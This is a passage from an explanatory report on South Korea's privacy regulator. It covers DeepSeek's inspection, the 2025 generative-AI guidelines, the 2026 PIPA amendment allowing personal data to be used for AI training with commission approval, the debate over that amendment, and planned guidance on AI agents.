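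The commission also does not appear to have explained why it imposed no penalty. Part of the reason is that it had opened a preliminary inspection, which normally ends in recommendations, and would have had to start a formal investigation to go further. It chose not to, although it had already penalised AliExpress, as IAPP notes, and Kakao Pay for sending customers' data abroad unlawfully. DeepSeek had also transferred data without consent, and its transfers included the text of private conversations.

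The commission may have thought a penalty was not worth pursuing. DeepSeek had been on the Korean market for only three months, it had cooperated, and its chatbot was free, so there was little Korean revenue on which to base a large penalty. A formal investigation would also have taken longer and might have led DeepSeek to stop cooperating. These are reasonable grounds for leniency, but if they were the commission's reasons, stating them would have helped other foreign developers.

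The commission has kept using recommendations for chatbots since then. In March 2026 it published an evaluation of privacy policies in seven sectors, and generative AI scored lowest for readability and accessibility. Foreign AI companies averaged 28.3 points for the appropriateness of their policies' content, and Korean ones averaged 44.6, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026). Some policies named the recipients of users' data only as "partners", and others gave no legal basis for processing. Eleven companies attended a meeting at the commission's invitation to discuss the results, but DeepSeek was not among them. The commission planned to issue recommendations to companies with weaker policies and to carry out a new evaluation in 2027.

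In May 2026, the commission announced a plan that makes this approach routine. The plan sorts sectors into high, medium and low risk. For the high-risk group, the commission will announce in advance which areas it intends to inspect, issue corrective recommendations for any shortcomings and then track the fixes for a set period, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and not in Italy

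Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved faster. It sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still reach the service. On 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The ban was still in force a year later.

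The Italian measure was formally much stronger. It was binding, and it covered the website and existing users, which the Korean suspension did not. But South Korea obtained more changes to the service. Christakis and Raj found in January 2026 that DeepSeek's privacy policy still offered Europeans no clear way to opt out of training, ten months after Koreans had received one. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the EU only on 28 May 2025, a week after the Greek authority had ordered it to.

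Christakis and Raj offer three explanations for the difference. They argue that the Korean commission's record, including its order to destroy Alipay's model, gave it more leverage by making the threat of enforcement credible. They also point to a Korean rule, strengthened in April 2025, that requires foreign companies with a business unit in the country to use it as their domestic agent. They suggest that South Korea mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country did.

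The argument about leverage has some merit, since the commission announced the Alipay order only nine days before it wrote to DeepSeek. But the record of Italy's Garante was at least as intimidating to a chatbot company. The Garante had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, while the Korean commission's only fine on OpenAI was less than US$3,000. If fear of sanctions had decided how DeepSeek responded to regulators, it should have been more careful with Italy.

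The rule on domestic agents came too late to explain much of DeepSeek's cooperation. DeepSeek had agreed to the suspension in February, introduced its opt-out and submitted its new privacy policy in March, and blocked the transfer of prompts by 10 April. In addition, the stronger rule applies to companies that have a business unit in South Korea, but DeepSeek had entered the market without a representative there.

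The commercial explanation has the best evidence. At a briefing in March 2025, Ko Hak-soo, then the commission's chair, said that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply with the law (Asia Business Daily, 2025). A company under inspection would naturally say this, but DeepSeek told the Italians that it had no plans for their market.

The two authorities also asked for different things. To satisfy the Garante, DeepSeek would have had to stop serving Italians. The Korean commission asked it to suspend new downloads temporarily, told it what to fix and let it decide when to return. DeepSeek could agree to this without giving up much, and a small company facing questions from a dozen countries would sensibly start with the regulator that offered it a way to return.

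The lenient terms also did little to address the intelligence service's concerns. DeepSeek may still send Korean users' data to China if it has a legal basis and discloses the transfers, and Korean officials cannot easily inspect the data there. Nam said the commission would rely on the domestic agent and on cooperation with foreign privacy regulators.

In its recommendations, the commission asked DeepSeek to destroy only the prompts held by Volcano Engine, not any model it had trained on prompts without proper notice. Three months earlier, the commission had ordered Alipay to destroy a model built on unlawfully transferred data. A similar order would have been hard to justify for a general-purpose model and harder to enforce, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so copies would have remained elsewhere.

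## Rules for training AI on personal data

Until August 2026, PIPA had no provisions on AI training, and developers had to work out how its general duties applied. The commission first tried to help in August 2023, when it published a policy direction with principles for each stage of AI development and promised quick answers to legal questions. Two years later it issued much more detailed guidelines on generative AI.

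### The guidelines of August 2025

The commission released the guidelines on 6 August 2025, after consulting outside experts and a council of officials and private-sector members. Asia Business Daily reports that it intended them particularly for businesses that build services on a commercial language model such as ChatGPT and those that adapt an open model with further training. *PIPC Issues Guidelines on the Processing of Personal Information* (2025), by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists the four stages of an AI system that the guidelines cover: setting the objective, planning a strategy, training and development, and deployment and management.

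At the first stage, the developer defines what the system is for, who will use it, how people might misuse it and what it cannot do. The developer then needs a legal basis for training on personal data, and the basis depends on where the data come from.

For public web pages, the developer may rely on its legitimate interests. Article 15 requires these to be "manifestly superior" to people's rights, and the processing must be closely related to those interests. A company that trains a general language model on news articles could plausibly pass this test, but one that gathers named individuals' posts and photographs to make them searchable would find it much harder. The commission warned that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even when anyone can see the data. A developer's safeguards probably matter a lot in this assessment, since the people on the pages have no say beforehand.

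Whether a company can train AI on data it already holds about its users depends mainly on why it collected the data. If training falls within the original purpose, the company can keep relying on the consent, contract or legitimate interest that justified the collection. If it does not, under the guidelines the company can show that training is reasonably related to that purpose, pseudonymise or anonymise the data, or find a separate legal basis such as new consent. An email provider that uses reported spam to improve its spam filter can probably show a reasonable relation, but Scatter Lab could not have done so when it used private messages from other apps to build a chatbot.

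Prompts are also user data, so the same tests should apply. A chatbot company collects a prompt to answer it, and can argue that improving the chatbot is part of the same service. The guidelines allow companies to improve AI services with data collected under consent, a contract or legitimate interests, which leaves room for this argument. But the commission had already asked chatbot companies to tell users clearly about such training, and DeepSeek added an opt-out while the commission was inspecting it. Prompts can also contain information about other people. A user who pastes in a colleague's medical history cannot consent on the colleague's behalf, so the developer would have to filter out such details or justify their use on another basis.

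In the second stage, the developer decides whether to buy access to a commercial model, adapt a published one or train a new one. The commission advises a privacy impact assessment if the project involves sensitive data or personal data on a large scale. For the assessment, the developer traces the data from collection to the model's output, looks for risks and plans how to reduce them. The assessment should cover ordinary leaks as well as risks specific to generative AI, such as false statements about real people and attacks that infer whose data was used in training.

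Most of the technical safeguards come at the third stage. Before training, developers should leave out web pages whose owners have forbidden scraping, check for biased or maliciously altered data, and delete, pseudonymise or anonymise resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and card numbers. They should then train the model to behave more safely and protect it against attempts to extract its training data. They should also restrict access to it, filter prompts and answers, and take extra care if the system looks things up in an outside database. These safeguards are meant to back each other up, since a model may repeat personal data that a filter missed or infer something sensitive that no single document contained.

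At the last stage, developers test the system before release and fix any privacy risks they find. They should also publish an acceptable use policy and give people a way to report harmful answers. People's ordinary rights under PIPA still apply, including the right to an explanation or review of an automated decision.

The guidelines put the chief privacy officer in charge throughout, who supervises the use of personal data, organises regular risk assessments and simulated attacks, and works with the heads of AI and information security. The commission recommends telling the board and promptly informing the relevant ministries if someone discovers a serious vulnerability.

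Since 11 September 2026, the law has given privacy officers more authority within their companies. Officers now report directly to the chief executive or the board, and companies above a set threshold need a board resolution to appoint or remove one and must notify the commission, as Shin & Kim explain in a note on the implementing decree. 방 (2026) reports in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화* that the change affects an estimated 700 to 800 designated officers and that the law now places final responsibility for data protection on the chief executive.

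The guidelines have no legal force. They combine the commission's interpretation of PIPA, which is risky for a company to ignore, with recommendations that go further than the statute. Skipping a simulated attack does not by itself break the law, but a developer that skips one may find it harder to show that it took proper security measures if the model later leaks personal data. A court could also reject the commission's view that legitimate interests can cover web data. Companies that want more certainty can ask the commission for an advance review or a no-action letter. Public bodies face firmer rules. MLex's *South Korea adds AI-specific privacy checks to impact assessments for public institutions* (2025) reports that the commission added criteria on AI training and operation to these bodies' impact assessments from 5 September 2025.

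### Why the guidelines were not enough

The guidelines could explain PIPA but could not change its limits on using data beyond the purpose for which they were collected. Asking millions of past customers for consent is slow, and many will not reply. Pseudonymised data are easier to use, and anonymised data fall outside the law. For some models, however, removing people's identities also removes what the model needs to learn.

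Self-driving cars are the standard example of how removing identifying details can make data less useful for training. 방 explains that the software learns not only to recognise people and vehicles but also from posture, small movements of pedestrians and drivers, and people's position relative to their surroundings. If faces are blurred along with number plates, the footage no longer shows whether a pedestrian has seen the car. Similarly, altering a voice enough to disguise the speaker can also change its tone and rhythm. Names are easy to remove from free text, but a detailed story may still identify its subject.

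The regulatory sandbox was a temporary solution. It exempts a new product or service from certain rules for a limited time and under conditions. PIPC says it let companies use video and voice containing personal data to develop delivery robots and other self-driving machines, as well as AI that detects phone scams. Approvals last two to four years. The commission presented a scam-detection case from July 2025 to foreign regulators as one of its main examples of AI policy, according to PIPC (2026).

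A sandbox is a poor permanent basis for training because a model may stay in use, and need retraining, long after a two-year approval expires. The exemptions also come from statutes that promote particular industries, and the commission considered their privacy safeguards insufficient. It wanted a permanent rule in the general privacy law, under its own supervision.

### The AI special provisions

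Two members of parliament from opposing parties, Min Byung-deok and Ko Dong-jin, introduced bills for such a rule in early 2025. A committee merged them, and the National Assembly passed the result on 20 August 2026. It adds Articles 28-12 to 28-15 to PIPA. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee describes each article in *NATIONAL ASSEMBLY PASSES PIPA AMENDMENT* (2026).

The new articles let a controller use personal data for AI development beyond the original purpose, without asking people again, if the commission approves. "Development" includes improving an existing model. The project must meet all three of these requirements:

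- It would be difficult to develop the technology with anonymised or pseudonymised data, given the kind of data and its relevance to the project.
- The controller has safeguards that meet standards in a presidential decree, such as a secure environment for processing the data.
- The purpose includes the public interest, the protection of the people concerned or of third parties, or a social benefit, and the risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests is manifestly low.

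The commission's English press release puts "or" between the first requirement and the public-interest purpose, which would allow a socially useful project to use identifiable data even where pseudonymised data would do. The "or" appears to be a mistake in an unofficial translation. In BKL's account of the articles, a project must meet all the requirements, and MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026), which summarises the official statement, also joins them with "and".

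The third requirement is the loosest. A purpose only has to "include" a public or social benefit, so a company may also expect to make money from the model. BKL advises applicants to point to benefits such as better safety, better accessibility or lower social costs, which most AI companies could claim in some form. The risk test looks stricter, but its strictness will depend on what the commission regards as "manifestly low".

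Approval covers a particular project, and the commission can attach conditions. It also decides which of PIPA's other rules to lift. These can include the limits on using data beyond its purpose, the duty to notify people about the use of their data, the special protection of sensitive data and resident registration numbers, the rules on cameras in public places, and the rules on entrusting data to contractors abroad. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to make clear that the commission must choose the exemptions case by case.

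The articles cover only a controller's own use of data it collected lawfully, a narrower scope than some headlines about "original data" suggest. They do not authorise new collection, and BKL cautions that giving data to a third party needs separate legal analysis, as does any project in a regulated sector such as finance. Alipay could not have relied on the articles for its scoring model, because the customer data reached it unlawfully.

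Higher-risk projects need a risk assessment before the commission decides. The decree sets the criteria for identifying these projects, which must take account of sensitive data, identification numbers and the likely effect on people. Under a July 2026 plan described by 방, officials receive the application, inspect the site and assess the risks before an expert committee and the commission consider the case. The commission can shorten the process for a project that is substantially the same as one already approved.

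The controller must add the purpose and the types of data to its privacy policy. The commission publishes the applicant's name, the main points of its review and a summary of any risk assessment. These disclosures may be the only notice many people get, since the commission can waive the duty to inform them individually. The right to ask a controller to stop processing one's data seems to still apply, because it is not on BKL's list of rules that the commission can waive, but few people will use it if they do not know about the project.

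The commission must check on approved projects periodically and can demand documents. It has to halt all processing under the approval in any of these situations:

- the controller obtained approval by deception or other improper means;
- the project no longer meets one of the three requirements;
- the controller breaks a condition of the approval;
- it does not start within six months and has no good reason for the delay;
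- circumstances have changed so much that the project clearly cannot achieve its purpose.

The controller must then take "necessary measures" and report back. BKL's account does not mention what happens to a model the controller has already trained. The Alipay order suggests that the commission might demand that the model be destroyed if the approval rested on false information. It would have less reason to do so if the controller had been honest and the project had become pointless.

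### An invented example: recorded calls and phone scams

Suppose a bank has recordings of two million calls to its customer service line. Customers agreed to be recorded so that the bank could handle complaints and settle disputes. The bank now wants to use the recordings to train a detector that analyzes calls and warns the customer if the caller seems to be a scammer.

The bank first checks whether it needs the special provisions. It would be risky to argue that scam detection is reasonably related to complaint handling. Both are services to customers, but the detector will analyse calls from strangers on people's own phones, which few customers would have expected when they agreed to a recording.

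Next, the bank pseudonymises written transcripts by replacing names and account numbers, then trains a test model on them. The model catches 70 of 100 scam calls. A model trained on the original audio catches 90, because the audio also conveys the scammer's urgency and the victim's hesitation. This comparison is good evidence for the first requirement. It also shows where the commission could set a limit. The model doesn't need the account numbers to detect scams, so the commission could require the bank to cut them from the audio and let it keep the rest.

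To meet the second requirement, the bank stores the recordings in a closed system, gives access to a few engineers and logs what they do. The third requirement is easier to meet than it would be for most products, because preventing fraud clearly serves the public and the detector produces only a warning, so it is unlikely to repeat what anyone said. The bank should still expect to do a risk assessment, because callers may have mentioned illnesses or debts and a false alarm could cut off a genuine call from a hospital.

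If the commission approves, the bank updates its privacy policy and starts within six months. It may not use the recordings to train a model that sells loans, because that is a different purpose. The approval also doesn't allow it to give the recordings to a start-up for the start-up's own products. A second bank with nearly the same detector could apply under the shorter procedure, but it would have to show that its own recordings and safeguards meet the requirements.

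### The draft decree

Many of the standards in this example depend on the presidential decree. The commission published a draft on 23 November 2026 and is taking comments until 4 January 2027, according to the news agency Newspim. The special provisions take effect on 9 March 2027, which leaves about nine weeks to consider the comments and finish the decree.

The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that a controller using the special provisions would have to appoint a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once the project no longer needs them. A second Segye Ilbo article adds that developers of technology with a high privacy risk would have to assess it in advance and strictly control who sees and uses the data. The duty to destroy data may prove awkward because developers often keep training sets to reproduce results, investigate faults and retrain models. They will want to argue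 that they need the data for as long as the product exists. If the commission accepts that argument, the duty will have little effect on successful products.

### The dispute over the commission's new role

Shortly before the final vote, the privacy lawyer Min (2026) objected in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* that the amendment changes who is trusted to decide how personal data is used. Normally the law sets limits, companies decide how to act within them, and the regulator steps in if they go too far. Under the special provisions, the commission decides whether a company may use the data. Min accepts that this is a pragmatic response to a shortage of training data but asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" Shin & Kim (2026) make a similar point more neutrally, calling the system a "de facto permission regime".

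The wording of the law gives some support to Min's objection. Terms such as "social benefit" and "manifestly low" leave the commission wide discretion, and three commissioners could be enough to approve a project if the ordinary quorum applies. The commission must then supervise the projects it approves, and stopping one that turns out to be riskier than expected means admitting that the original decision was wrong. The people in the training data have no formal role in the procedure BKL describes, and they may find it hard to challenge an approval they don't know about.

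The commission argues that the new law is better than the alternatives. The sandbox already allowed companies to use identifiable data, but with fewer safeguards, in the commission's view. Under the new law, each project needs a purpose beyond profit, a reason why pseudonymised data is not enough, and a public record. Song said the provisions offer "a reasonable framework" at a time when AI development affects national competitiveness, and that they let government and business plan supervision together. Both main parties supported the law.

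Prior approval seems better than letting companies decide for themselves when a project's benefits justify overriding the original purpose. Scatter Lab, for example, thought "new service development" was enough. But this argument holds only if outsiders can check the commission's decisions. The law requires the commission to publish the main points of each review, which could mean a few lines or a full explanation of why the risk was low. Full explanations would gradually make the vague requirements more like rules and would answer much of Min's criticism.

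Staffing is a more practical worry, because periodic checks on approved AI projects will compete with leak cases for the same staff. By October 2026 the commission had received more than twice as many leak reports as in all of 2025, according to an iNews24 report on a 7 December press briefing. The article also quotes Song as saying that more investigators will arrive in early 2027.

### Consent reform and AI agents

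The special provisions may soon be only one of several ways to avoid asking for consent repeatedly. The commission plans to publish a wider reform in December 2026 and then seek legislation. 최 (2026), in *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표*, reports that companies could more often rely on a contract or legitimate interests when they need ordinary personal data to provide a service. Sensitive data, such as health and biometric information, would still require separate consent. In an online consultation with 1,333 participants, 94% said that clear notice and the ability to refuse at any time mattered more than consent in advance. Participants in such a consultation are unlikely to be representative of the public, but the result is consistent with the commission's plans.

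The commission is preparing separate guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent that books a trip may read its user's email, calendar and payment details, and pass some of them to several companies. In July and August 2026, members of the commission's public-private council interviewed 15 organisations that develop or use AI. 방 reports that the organisations named two main risks: giving agents too much access, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The organisations asked for standards on when an agent needs a person's approval, which of the companies involved is responsible, and how long to keep the personal data in an agent's logs and memory.

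Song said on 7 December that an agent should have access only to the minimum information it needs for the task, and that accessing more could exceed the user's consent. The commission expects to publish the guidance the same month. It will mainly explain how the existing law applies, though Song acknowledged that some questions about agents will need new rules. An agent's logs could also be valuable training data. A company that wanted to use them would have to consider whether training fits the purpose for which the data was originally collected, as it would with old customer records.
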